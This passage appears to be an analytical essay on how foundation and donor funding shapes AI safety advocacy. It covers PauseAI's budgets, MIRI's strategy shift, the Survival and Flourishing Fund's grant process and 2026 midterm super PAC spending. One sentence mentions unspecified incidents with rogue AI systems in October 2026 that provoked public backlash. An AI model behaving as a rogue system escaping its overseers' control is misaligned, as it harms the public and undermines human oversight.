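White's letters are unusually good evidence of conversion because they show him adjusting a proposal he had doubts about. Other scholars have argued that the NAACP made a sensible choice to stay solvent. Francis accepts this as a partial explanation but thinks it leaves out the unequal power between white donors and Black leaders who had almost no other sources of funding. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation had supported the NAACP, and no donor had given it as much as $1,000.

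John Fabian Witt, who wrote a history of the fund, once suggested that the NAACP had captured the fund instead. James Weldon Johnson, one of the NAACP's leaders, sat on the fund's board and on the committee that designed the grant. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, Witt (2025) now prefers the term "mutual remaking". Black organisations learned about organising from the unions the fund supported, and the unions learned how much their own members' racism held them back.

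The fund changed the problem the NAACP worked on more clearly than it moderated the NAACP's tactics. The NAACP had already lobbied presidents and won a Supreme Court case. Several of the fund's directors were Communists or sympathisers who opposed the grant because they preferred more radical groups, so the case also differs from the usual idea of a cautious foundation restraining radicals.

### Building moderate organisations

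Foundations can also influence a movement without changing any existing group. The sociologist Tim Bartley described this in a 2007 study of forest certification, a system of labels for wood from responsibly managed forests. In the 1980s and 1990s, activists had campaigned for boycotts of tropical timber. Several American foundations coordinated their grants to build up certification bodies and bring environmental groups into the project. Activists kept protesting, but they could now use protests to press retailers to buy certified wood, a change that a count of protests might not have shown.

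Money is seldom the only reason new groups appear. Minkoff (1995) found that both outside funding and the level of protest helped explain the founding of Black organisations between 1955 and 1985.

*Foundations, ENGOs, Clean-Growth Networks and the Integral State* (2020) mapped the ties in Canada between foundations, companies and environmental groups that favour "clean growth". The ties didn't extend to the movement's more critical groups. This looks like selection by funders, although a map of current ties can't show whether the critical groups ever asked for money.

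### What larger studies have found

Much of the quantitative research concerns government grants, which may affect charities differently from foundation grants. *Biting the Hand that Feeds You* (Cameron, Dicks and Swiss, 2025) reviews this work. Most studies find that charities with government money do more advocacy, but several find that these charities prefer private contact with officials to public pressure. This pattern is hard to interpret because 36 of the 38 studies in a 2016 review by Jiahuan Lu used data from only one year. Researchers could compare charities with and without grants, but couldn't see how a charity changed after getting one.

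Cameron and colleagues instead used Canadian tax records from 2003 to 2017. Charities had to report what they spent urging the public to contact officials about a law or policy, not counting private lobbying. Charities with federal funding were more likely to report such spending, up to a point, which is the opposite of what we would expect if government money discouraged outside work. The likelihood was highest when federal money made up 2–20% of revenue for large and medium-sized charities, and 20–50% for small ones.

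A grant may pay for a charity's office and free its other income, if it has any, for campaigning. Politically active charities may also be better at winning grants, so the figures don't prove that the money caused the appeals.

Canada removed its limits on this kind of spending at the end of 2018. In interviews for a related project, charities said the change had made almost no difference to how much they campaigned. Factors such as staff time, their boards' attitude to risk and their relationships with funders still constrained them. If American charities are similar, looser lobbying limits might not lead to many more public campaigns.

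Two Czech studies also count against a simple version of the theory. Císař and Vráblíková found that sufficient European Union funding made it easier for Czech groups to take part in cross-border protests and had no effect on their cross-border lobbying. Koubek followed Czech Romani organisations from 1992 to 2012 and found that they didn't protest before or after European money arrived. A researcher who looked only at the later years could easily have blamed the money for the lack of protest.

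Witt doubts that making one tactic cheaper necessarily draws people away from others. He compares tactics to the ingredients of a pie crust. If flour gets cheaper, a cook who needs a fixed ratio of flour to butter makes more crust and so uses more butter too. By this reasoning, grants for research could leave a movement with more money for campaigns. But this only works if a group can spend its savings on other tactics, and a group funded almost entirely by restricted research grants has no savings to move.

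### Telling selection from conversion

To tell whether a funder's grants change groups or the funder picks groups that already work the way it prefers, a researcher would need to know what the groups did before they wanted its money, and what happened to similar groups that didn't get it. The researcher could compare, for example, the share of staff time that groups spend on public campaigning.

| Groups | Before applying | Three years later | Change |
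|---|---|---|---|
| Received a grant | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
| Rejected | 50% | 45% | −5 points |

After three years, the rejected groups' rate of campaigning is 35 percentage points higher than the grantees'. Thirty of those points existed before anyone applied, so the grants did not cause them. The grantees' campaigning then fell by five points more than the rejected groups' did. Those five points are the best estimate of conversion, provided the two sets of groups would have changed by the same amount without the grants.

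If applicants learn a funder's unspoken expectations, as Oliver Habryka claimed about Open Philanthropy, some will become quieter before they apply, and the comparison will wrongly count that change as selection. To detect it, the researcher would need records from before a group's leaders had thought about that funder.

When an outspoken group such as the Center for AI Policy closes, a survey of the surviving groups will show a more moderate field, even if none of them has changed.

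### A field that began with experts and donors

Civil rights donors encountered a movement that was already protesting in the streets, whereas AI safety had no such movement for donors to moderate. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe a field that a small circle of thinkers started with money from a few private donors. One of its first organisations, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI and turned to the dangers in 2005.

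The field's early members treated AI risk mainly as a technical problem, and few members of the public can help with a mathematical problem about the goals of an AI system. Climate and animal-welfare campaigners had presented theirs as social problems from early on, which gave ordinary people something to do, such as eating less meat or joining a protest. Campos and Schiff think the technical framing led the field to miss some useful methods. They cite Henry Spira, an animal-welfare campaigner who had little money but won changes from large companies by using hostile advertisements and demonstrations while talking regularly with their staff. People in AI safety had plenty of friends at AI companies, but until 2023 almost nobody was organising demonstrations.

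By 2023, Open Philanthropy had spent about $330 million on training, conferences, university research and new organisations. Funders' choices about which groups to start and support therefore explain the field's preference for inside work much better than grants changing groups' views. The preference also came before the money, since MIRI and its circle were writing papers and talking to technologists years before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant.

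Some people who would have organised a public campaign may still have taken research fellowships instead, because those came with a salary. Nobody can count how many campaigns this prevented, and there might have been very few anyway, since AI attracted little public attention before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. After that, public concern rose and Open Philanthropy quickly expanded its policy grants, which is closer to what Jenkins and Halcli would expect of funders.

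Conversion may be more likely now than at the start. Francis argues that funders have most influence when other funders are scarce and organisations are young or short of money. Many AI safety groups are young and depend heavily on one adviser. Coefficient Giving also seeks out most of its grantees, much as the Garland Fund did after 1929. The comparison is limited, because a founder whom Coefficient recruits for a new project has no earlier agenda to displace.

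### Quiet groups, refused money and open critics

When Jason Green-Lowe counted the staff of AI policy organisations, he noticed that some prefer to look like ordinary think tanks. A cautious donor might encourage this, but Green-Lowe wrote that some groups simply wanted to avoid attacks from politicians like Senator Ted Cruz. He thought this was self-defeating, because an official who thinks a group is just another national security think tank has no special reason to call it in an AI emergency. He didn't name the groups, so outsiders can't check whether any of them spoke more freely before they had funding.

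Luke Muehlhauser acknowledged that other groups may turn down certain donors because of the donors' links to AI companies. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, had a similar worry a century earlier. He was happy to take money that Black organisations could spend independently, but distrusted grants that required them to "cooperate" with a white board. Only a group with another source of income can afford to refuse money. Refusing suggests that the group fears the donor's influence, or at least fears that others will suspect such influence, but it doesn't show that groups which accept the money change.

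ControlAI has gone further and published a long criticism of Open Philanthropy. According to Transformer, the group grew out of Conjecture, an AI start-up. It could afford its blimp in its first year, so its money didn't follow a popular campaign but seems to have come with the founders' plan.

ControlAI's criticism is good evidence that a group can attack the field's dominant funder and continue to operate. We can learn little from it about conversion, because a group that neither wants nor expects a funder's money has no reason to be polite. Evidence from grantees is more useful. In one small example, Transformer reported the criticism and disclosed in the next sentence that Coefficient Giving was its main funder.

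MIRI did the opposite of what channelling theory predicts. It had spent most of its history on technical research, with Open Philanthropy among its funders. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because its leaders no longer expected research to solve the problem in time. In 2025 two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt to developing superintelligence.

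The money came before MIRI's change of strategy but doesn't seem to have caused it. In 2021, when MIRI was still mainly a research organisation, it received about $20 million in cryptocurrency, mostly from one anonymous donor. The gifts let it change its strategy without first persuading a grantmaker. This fits Francis's view that funders gain influence when a group needs their money, though a single case can't rule out that MIRI's leaders would have made the same change without the gifts.

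The collapse of FTX could provide a better test, because it cut groups' funding for reasons unrelated to their tactics. If scarcity makes groups more obedient, those that had relied on FTX should have become more cautious in public over the next year or two than similar groups that never took its money. A researcher could check this by comparing the groups' public statements and old versions of their websites.

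## Who pays for protest and pause campaigns

PauseAI has run on less than $600,000 since it began in 2023. That is about $200,000 a year, the smallest grant Coefficient Giving usually preferred to make under its AI governance call. In 2025, AI safety funders gave more than 900 times PauseAI's three-year total.

The $600,000 figure comes from a 2026 appeal for donations by da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Maxime Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive, so the account of what the money achieved comes from the group itself. It leaves out PauseAI US, a separate organisation with different leaders.

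### What PauseAI's money bought

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI as a server on the chat platform Discord. Members began handing out flyers and writing to politicians in their own countries, usually with no experience of either. PauseAI later raised enough to hire two contractors, who helped organise a training conference for dozens of volunteers in 2025. An early tally by PauseAI listed more than 15 protests in seven countries. By 2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries.

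In the six months before the appeal, PauseAI ran a campaign across 12 national groups, held a conference at the European Parliament and brought 300 people to a protest in London, which its leaders call the largest AI safety protest so far. Its British group had also persuaded 60 politicians to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

All this cost roughly $13,000 per country per year, because almost everyone worked for free. On an undated funding page, which seems to predate the current paid team, PauseAI reported about €90,000 in the bank and more than €40,000 in "microgrants" to volunteers' projects. It also received free Google advertising worth $10,000 a month. A full year of that would be worth $120,000, more than half of PauseAI's average annual cash budget.

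The same page set out what PauseAI would do with more.

| New money | What PauseAI planned to add |
|---|---|
| None | An organising director |
| €200,000 | A social media director, a video creator and a web designer |
| €600,000 | Directors for campaigns, press and policy |
| €1.2 million or more | Money for national and local groups, and a public relations agency |

By the time of the appeal, PauseAI had a paid core team that included Fournes and directors of organising and communications. Its leaders expected the money to run out in October 2026. The British group also sought money in 2026, applying for core funding on Manifund's *PauseAI UK* page. Its account there stood at zero, although it may have had money elsewhere.

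### One bitcoin for PauseAI US

PauseAI US nearly ran out of money in late 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it several "speculation grants", which are quick grants that individual advisers make from their own budgets before a main round, but then gave it nothing in the main round. In an appeal that November, PauseAI US (2024) wrote that it had not expected this and had enough money only until the end of the year.

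PauseAI US asked for $150,000 to last until the middle of 2025. Salaries cost $260,000 a year, or about $87,000 for each of the three staff it named if split equally. Running costs were about $24,000 a year, and events cost at most $15,000. The money would fund a protest every quarter, monthly flyering, at least two lobbying events and the work of Felix De Simone, who had met with 16 congressional offices since August and planned to meet with more than 50 others within six months. PauseAI US therefore did a fair amount of inside work too, although it said that its authority as a lobbyist came from grassroots supporters.

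Greg Colbourn gave $90,000, or 60% of the target. He wrote that a global moratorium was "pretty much the only way" to survive the next five to ten years, and that there was no point in being rich when the world ends. He was disappointed that the big funders still focused on technical safety research, where he saw little progress even in theory. He encouraged others with at least a million dollars to give similar amounts, and said he planned to give about as much to the global PauseAI.

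He gave a single bitcoin, and Manifund helped him arrange the transfer. Because he donated it directly instead of selling it first, he avoided British capital gains tax and could give about 32% more. That figure fits the 24% tax rate Britain had just introduced. If nearly all the bitcoin's value was profit, selling it would have left him with about $68,400, and the $90,000 he gave is 32% more than that.

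Grantable's *Pauseai Us* page, which draws on American tax filings, lists a single grant to the group, $100,000 from Manifund's charity in 2024 for the same six-month project. That sum probably includes Colbourn's gift. If so, all other donors through Manifund gave about $10,000 that year. Six of the gifts listed on Manifund's *PauseAI US* page range from $50 to $1,500 and average about $590. Replacing Colbourn's gift would take roughly 150 gifts of that average size.

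### The Future of Life Institute, Buterin and Tallinn

The Future of Life Institute has not had to worry about funding its next six months since 2021, when Vitalik Buterin gave it a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him half the supply without asking. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million, more than a thousand times what PauseAI has spent. It can pay for its own campaigns and make grants without persuading another foundation that public pressure works.

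Buterin's later writing suggests some sympathy for a pause. In January 2025 he wrote that, if making people legally liable for AI harms proved too weak, he would favour a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. This is poor evidence of why he made the gift, because he wrote it more than three years later and in 2021 he was also trying to get rid of tokens he had never wanted.

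Jaan Tallinn, who wants legal limits on AI development, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He doesn't choose the fund's grants himself, so a protest group that wants his money usually has to convince his advisers. Commenters on the PauseAI US appeal disagreed about why he delegates these decisions. One said it was because of his investments in AI companies, but that the people he appoints may be more biased toward the AI industry than they realise. Another, whom at least one reader thought better informed, said his reasons were mostly unrelated to those investments.

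Dustin Moskovitz supplied nearly half of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. A grant from the fund is therefore no longer clear evidence that a group has a donor outside Coefficient Giving's circle.

### How one enthusiast can get a group funded

The fund calls its method the S-process. Several recommenders read the applications, and each one states how valuable the first dollars to a group would be, then the next dollars, and so on. The values normally fall, because a group does its most useful work first. The recommenders discuss the applications and can revise their numbers. A computer then simulates the recommenders taking turns giving away small amounts, each time to the group where they value the next dollars most, given what it has already received from everyone. The donors see the result, decide how much weight to give each recommender, and set the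 final grants.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Tom, each control $300,000 and give it away in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much each recommender values the first, second and third $100,000 given to each group.

| Group | Ana's values | Tom's values |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10, 8, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Think tank | 9, 7, 6 | 5, 3, 2 |
| Protest group | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 6, 2 |

Ana thinks protest is useless. Tom likes it better than anything else, though only for the first $200,000.

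| Turn | Recommender | Recipient | Value of this $100,000 to the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Research lab | 10 |
| 2 | Tom | Protest group | 7 |
| 3 | Ana | Think tank | 9 |
| 4 | Tom | Protest group | 6 |
| 5 | Ana | Research lab | 8 |
| 6 | Tom | Research lab | 4 |

The lab gets $300,000, the protest group $200,000 and the think tank $100,000. Tom switches to the lab on his last turn because a third payment to the protest group is worth only 2 to him.

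A committee that averaged the two sets of values would instead give the lab and the think tank $300,000 each and the protest group nothing. The protest group's first $100,000 would score 3.5, lower than even the think tank's third payment, which would score 4. When the recommenders take turns, Tom's enthusiasm counts in full for his half of the money, whatever Ana thinks, and the think tank gets $200,000 less than it would from the committee. The real simulation uses more recommenders and much smaller steps, so who goes first matters little.

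Tom could be wrong. Ana can try to change his mind during the discussion, but her zeros don't cancel his sevens, so if she knew of a danger like the one that emerged at Stop AI, she would have to persuade Tom or the donors. A donor who trusted Tom less could give him control of only $100,000, and the protest group would then get no more than that.

The method also depends on having someone like Tom among the recommenders. PauseAI US evidently had supporters among the people who make speculation grants, but either nobody in the main round valued it highly enough or the donors cut the amount the simulation allocated to it. A group can go from several grants to none because the fund changed its recommenders, even if the group's work is no worse than before.

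### The case that grassroots groups are underfunded

The most recent account of these groups is *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), a roundup compiled by Vael Gates and an anonymous co-author. It appeared on November 25, about a month after PauseAI had expected to run out of money. The groups wrote most of their own entries and nobody independently checked the claims, so the roundup can't be used to measure the groups' finances.

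Gates argued that grassroots groups, both charities and 501(c)(4)s, had been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety, and that this was not widely known. Gates thought grassroots work was arguably the field's most underfunded area, perhaps along with media advocacy, given its urgency and how much it might achieve. Donors should think in weeks rather than months, because moving money takes time and using it to build a working organisation takes longer.

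Gates also said that a group that is always short of money can develop a "scarcity mindset" and stop attempting ambitious things, even when it has the chance. If this is common, a funder who judges such a group by its record will underestimate what it could do with a proper budget. But every unsuccessful group can offer the same excuse, so a funder could test it by giving a larger grant for one project and seeing whether the group attempts more.

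Gates knows the work well but has a stake in the argument, having founded Humans in Control in January 2026. This American group wants AI safeguards to be a serious issue in the 2028 presidential election. Its charity funds public education and volunteer training, while its 501(c)(4) funds work on candidates. Its paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit their own teams. In August Gates handed the leadership to Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org and has worked on presidential campaigns.

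Protest and pause groups have tiny budgets. Hashim and Irwin reported that in October 2026 the Anthropic-backed group Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting one congressional candidate, five times what PauseAI had spent since 2023. To show that the groups are underfunded, Gates also needs evidence that their next dollar would do more good than a dollar spent elsewhere.

Da Rui and Fournes offered the fullest argument for this. A politician may hear an excellent briefing on AI risk, believe it and still do nothing, because acting would annoy a powerful industry and few voters have asked for it. More briefings won't change that, but acting becomes politically safer if her constituents write to her steadily for six months. On this view, protest groups make the field's policy experts more effective, so even a donor who mainly cares about the experts' proposals should pay for some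 organising.

Their main example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who told PauseAI at its Brussels conference that she agreed with it but needed more public support. She may have meant it, though asking for public support is also a polite way for a politician to avoid making a promise. British evidence suggests that public pressure matters less, since few of the parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement seem to have done so because of public emails. But signing a statement is much easier for a politician than voting for a pause, and pressure from voters may matter more when the decision is harder.

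The appeal also has an answer to Luke Muehlhauser's suspicion that political will comes mostly from events. Da Rui and Fournes agree that a shock could suddenly make a pause possible, but think that only an existing movement can use the opportunity. On this view, donors have to fund the movement before the shock comes. The timing in 2026 was unlucky, because PauseAI expected to run out of money in October. By the middle of that month, according to Hashim and Irwin, several incidents with rogue AI systems had produced a public backlash and voters overwhelmingly wanted regulation.

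### Doubts about effectiveness and size

Manifund's research proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk* describes a "mobilization gap" in which polls find majorities in favour of stronger AI regulation, but few people join a group or attend a demonstration. PauseAI's leaders see this gap as room to grow, because there are still many worried people to recruit. They may be right, but people have worried about AI for years without forming a movement, which could also mean that it doesn't matter enough to most of them to spend a day protesting.

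People who worry about AI also don't all want the same thing. Transformer has pointed out that striking Hollywood writers, residents who oppose a data centre and researchers who study superintelligence have little in common, whereas climate activists at least agree that the world should stop heating. But *The AI safety movement needs normies*, also published in Transformer, argues that a broader base may be the field's only way to get what it wants.

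The two PauseAI organisations differ in whom they will work with. PauseAI US welcomes anyone who wants a pause for any reason, including climate activists and artists worried about copyright, and works with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The global PauseAI focuses only on catastrophic risk and won't associate itself with general hostility to AI, because it fears that such hostility could turn violent or make the organisation look opposed to technology. A donor who dislikes one approach might well support the other, so funders have little reason to assess the two organisations as one.

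Donors who accept the case for protest can still doubt a group's other work. One reader of the 2024 appeal was confident that PauseAI US could run protests but asked what its lobbying added when the Center for AI Policy and others were already meeting congressional staff. PauseAI US replied that its requests make other groups' look more reasonable, and that it focuses on an international treaty while they work mostly on American law. The reply is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

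The groups don't yet have good evidence of what works. In the LessWrong version of PauseAI's appeal, a volunteer who helps a small national chapter write to members of parliament admitted that the metrics were vaguer than in a day job in IT and that the chapter was still working out how to track its results. Humans in Control wrote that it was too early to know whether its volunteers would stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that could run without staff. This leaves grantmakers with little to compare against a research lab's published papers.

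Nobody knows how much money these groups could use well. PauseAI's history gives some reason for caution. Until recently, about 20 people shared its leadership, and different ones came to each meeting. Its first team retreat produced no clear results. Its groups sometimes collapsed when one or two volunteers moved away or got busy. Fournes's new structure, with a small executive team and a board, should make a large grant easier to manage, but it is less than a year old.

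In 2025 Ben and Severin, who ran letter-writing sessions on PauseAI's Discord server, compared the outreach groups that people could join. They found ControlAI's strategy the most convincing, but it had barely begun to build a way to use large numbers of volunteers. PauseAI seemed best prepared for new members. At the time ControlAI was hiring and had spoken to 70 British parliamentarians, of whom 31 had agreed to take a public stand. ControlAI could spend a grant on salaries quite quickly, whereas PauseAI has to use money to train organisers, most of whom work unpaid in the evenings.

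Even so, the amounts are modest. PauseAI's most ambitious published plan started at €1.2 million, which is less than the Center for AI Policy's annual payroll and a tiny fraction of Coefficient Giving's 2026 budget. A funder could support PauseAI at that level for a year and lose very little if it turned out to have expanded too fast. Funders worry more about the harm a badly run campaign could do than about the cost of the grant.

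Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge another possible harm, "crowding out", in which PauseAI takes donations that would have done more good elsewhere. They propose to watch whether PauseAI's money comes from the same donors who support other valuable work, and say they would shrink or merge if the money would do more good there. Colbourn's $90,000 gift to PauseAI US is mildly reassuring, because he was unhappy with the field's emphasis on technical research and probably wouldn't have given the money to a lab instead.

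### Planning, pay and independence

PauseAI US had less than two months' money left when it wrote its 2024 appeal. In the half-year it hoped to fund, it planned to rebuild its website, fix its legal and administrative systems and free its director from paperwork, while also holding protests and lobbying. The organisational improvements would bring benefits over years. An organisation that may close in June has good reason to postpone them and hold another march, because donors can see a march.

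Uncertain funding affects volunteers too. In the comments on PauseAI's 2026 appeal, one reader asked how the group was telling its chapter organisers that central funding might stop in October, and what would happen to projects in progress. Local chapters mostly run themselves, so they could survive for a while, but they would lose the training, materials and coordination that made them more than separate local clubs. Volunteers who stopped might not start again when the money returned.

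Low pay keeps a group's costs down but limits who can work there, since few people with rent to pay can spend three years as an unpaid national organiser. PauseAI's first leaders were therefore people who could afford to volunteer or who cared enough to live on very little. PauseAI moved to a paid team in 2026 without backing from a large foundation. Suzanne Staggenborg described a similar change in abortion-rights groups, which career activists professionalised from within.

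Small donors give these groups freedoms that Coefficient Giving's grantees may lack. PauseAI US announced on its Manifund page that it no longer worked with the platform because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud in the FTX case. Manifund had handled the largest gift to PauseAI US's 2024 appeal, so leaving was costly for a group that had recently been weeks from running out of money. Humans in Control accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies but refuses them from founders and top executives. Anthropic's founders hold some of the largest fortunes in the field, so this rule could cost the group a great deal.

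If Colbourn did supply nine-tenths of the money that PauseAI US raised through Manifund in 2024, that income was even more concentrated than the AI safety field's as a whole. His views matched the group's, so he had no need to push it in any direction. But an individual donor like him can lose interest, change his mind or have less to give if the price of bitcoin falls, and he has no staff to warn the group to look for other funding.

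## The growth of money for elections and media campaigns

Political committees that want stricter AI rules spent $44.4 million on the 2026 US midterm elections, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). PauseAI ran for three years on less than a seventieth of that. Large donors had begun to pay for outside work, but mostly for election advertising and, on a smaller scale, journalism.

Gage's figure comes from Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings and covers only independent expenditures, meaning money a committee spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. Curi reported $48 million in mid-October, a total that includes personal donations from AI researchers. Either sum is about 2.5% of what AI safety funders expected to give in 2026, but well above the $27.9 million that industry-backed committees spent.

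### The industry's money came first

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose politicians it thought were holding back the AI industry (Fortune, 2025). Its largest donors were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which had built a huge fund to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties.

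Three months later, former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that has three super PACs, one for each party and one for both. By the end of June 2026 it said it had raised $80 million, which its organisers credited to a backlash against the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

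Individual donors gave similar reasons. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who donated $500,000, said in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that Leading the Future had "motivated me in particular". Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi he didn't want fear of a rich opponent to keep politicians silent about AI. The timing supports these accounts, though resisting a powerful industry is also a flattering motive to claim.

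Leading the Future had less money than its launch suggested. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* put its total at $75 million by June 2026, about the sum of three $25 million gifts from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. Brockman then withdrew a planned second $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Hashim and Irwin wrote that another backer, Ron Conway, regretted giving.

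### Anthropic, its staff and undisclosed donors

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and promised another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Anthropic barred the group from spending its donations on elections. The restriction may matter less than it appears to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for public education and spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

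Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million directly to the super PACs, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research there, gave $100,000. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) also reported more than $2 million in gifts from employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The filings reveal few of the original donors. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Jobs and Democracy, Public First's committee for Democrats, had raised $20.74 million by the end of September. About 94% of that came from Public First Action and a sister committee. The six individuals among its ten largest donors gave a total of $237,000, or about 1%.

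Public First Action supplied $15.4 million of the total. If it respected Anthropic's restriction, all of that money came from other donors, whom it doesn't have to name. Transformer had earlier traced at least $5.5 million of such money. It criticised the secrecy because Public First Action wants AI companies to be more open and because Leading the Future's super PAC names its donors. Cohen thought the arrangement was "pretty standard".

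Neither Coefficient Giving nor Longview is among the ten largest donors to Jobs and Democracy, though people they advise could have given personally to Public First Action without outsiders knowing. The known donors are mostly a company, its staff and other people who work on AI, so the growth of election spending isn't good evidence that the field's main grantmakers changed their minds.

### The races and their results

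| Group | Known backers | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | Public First network, AI staff | Mainly supported Democrats | Lost its largest primary; its main general-election candidates won |
| Defending Our Values | Public First network | Supported Republicans | Most lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers, unions for teachers and academics | Opposed candidates with industry support | All five general-election targets lost |
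| Tomorrow Together | Led by Democratic strategists | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |
| Dream NYC | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street | Supported Alex Bores | He lost |

Guardrails Alliance raised $11.7 million through its super PAC and 501(c)(4) combined, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, backed another committee, You Can Push Back, which Gage lists as an ally of Public First.

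The largest contest was a June primary for a House seat in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety bill. Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million supporting him, or 81% of what it had spent on candidates by December. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost, but the industry network gained little because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation". The heavy spending may have drawn Lasher's attention to AI, or he may have held these views anyway.

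Most of the money went to the primaries, and much less to close races in November.

| Race | Pro-safety committees | Industry committees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | $15.0 million for Bores | $8.1 million against Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | – | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Florida's 25th District | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Moskowitz won |
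| Nebraska, Senate | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | – | Ricketts won |

The November figures come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

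Supporters of these committees can easily read too much into their win rates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A committee can raise its win rate by giving small amounts to candidates who were going to win anyway.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together didn't do this, but they had a different advantage because they mostly opposed Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage credits them with 11 wins against 11 targets. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both groups' lists, so they opposed ten people, nine of them Republicans.

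If each of Tomorrow Together's six targets had an 80% chance of losing without its spending, and the races were independent, all six would still have lost about 26% of the time. A national swing would make six losses even more likely, because it affects the races together. A better test of the spending's effect would compare the swing in the districts these groups chose with the swing in similar districts they ignored.

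The polling is also inconclusive. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cited a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI hadn't decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

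### Journalism and advertising

Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had pledged to spend $10 million on coverage of AI by the end of 2027. Its new fund will make grants to newsrooms and other reporting projects. Tani described the center as close to the AI safety movement.

In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) used such ties to question whether groups like Tarbell are independent. The concern is reasonable, since a funder can influence coverage by choosing which subjects reporters have time to investigate. But journalists can also embarrass their funders' allies. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published the criticism of Public First Action's secret donors. Funding journalism therefore gives a donor less control over the message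 than buying a television advertisement.

Total media spending isn't publicly known, because the Future of Life Institute doesn't publish what it pays for online content about AI risk.

Most of Coefficient Giving's known support for communications goes to professionals who write or talk to policymakers, at Transformer, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Foundation for American Innovation. The published record contains no comparable grant from Longview, though Longview's private advice to donors could have led to some.

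### Why large donors might prefer campaigns to organisers

Professional campaigns may suit large donors better than grassroots organising because they can spend money quickly, produce results that a donor can count, and employ experienced staff. Donors can also stop them without abandoning thousands of volunteers. This is only a hypothesis, since the donors who explained their gifts mostly talked about Leading the Future.

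There is strong evidence that money for elections can be raised and spent quickly. Public First Action said it raised $80 million in about eight months, and its Democratic committee was able to spend $15 million on one primary because advertising is for sale in almost any quantity. PauseAI couldn't have used that much because it has to train organisers first.

Donors also got experienced staff. Two former members of Congress founded Public First Action, and Rob Flaherty, one of Tomorrow Together's leaders, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Donors who doubt that volunteers can stay on message may feel safer with people who have run campaigns. Guardrails Alliance is a partial exception, because tech workers and unions help fund it.

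Donors can count advertisements and election wins more easily than they can measure a new volunteer's confidence or skill, but those counts don't show whether the money changed anything. Donors who prefer campaigns because the results are measurable may therefore learn little from those results.

Leading the Future is the best example of how easily donors can stop giving. Brockman cancelled his gift, and the network spent little on competitive races after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A protest group that cut back this sharply would lose volunteers who might not return. Candidates also face a risk, because they can't rely on money that donors may withdraw in the last two months of a campaign.

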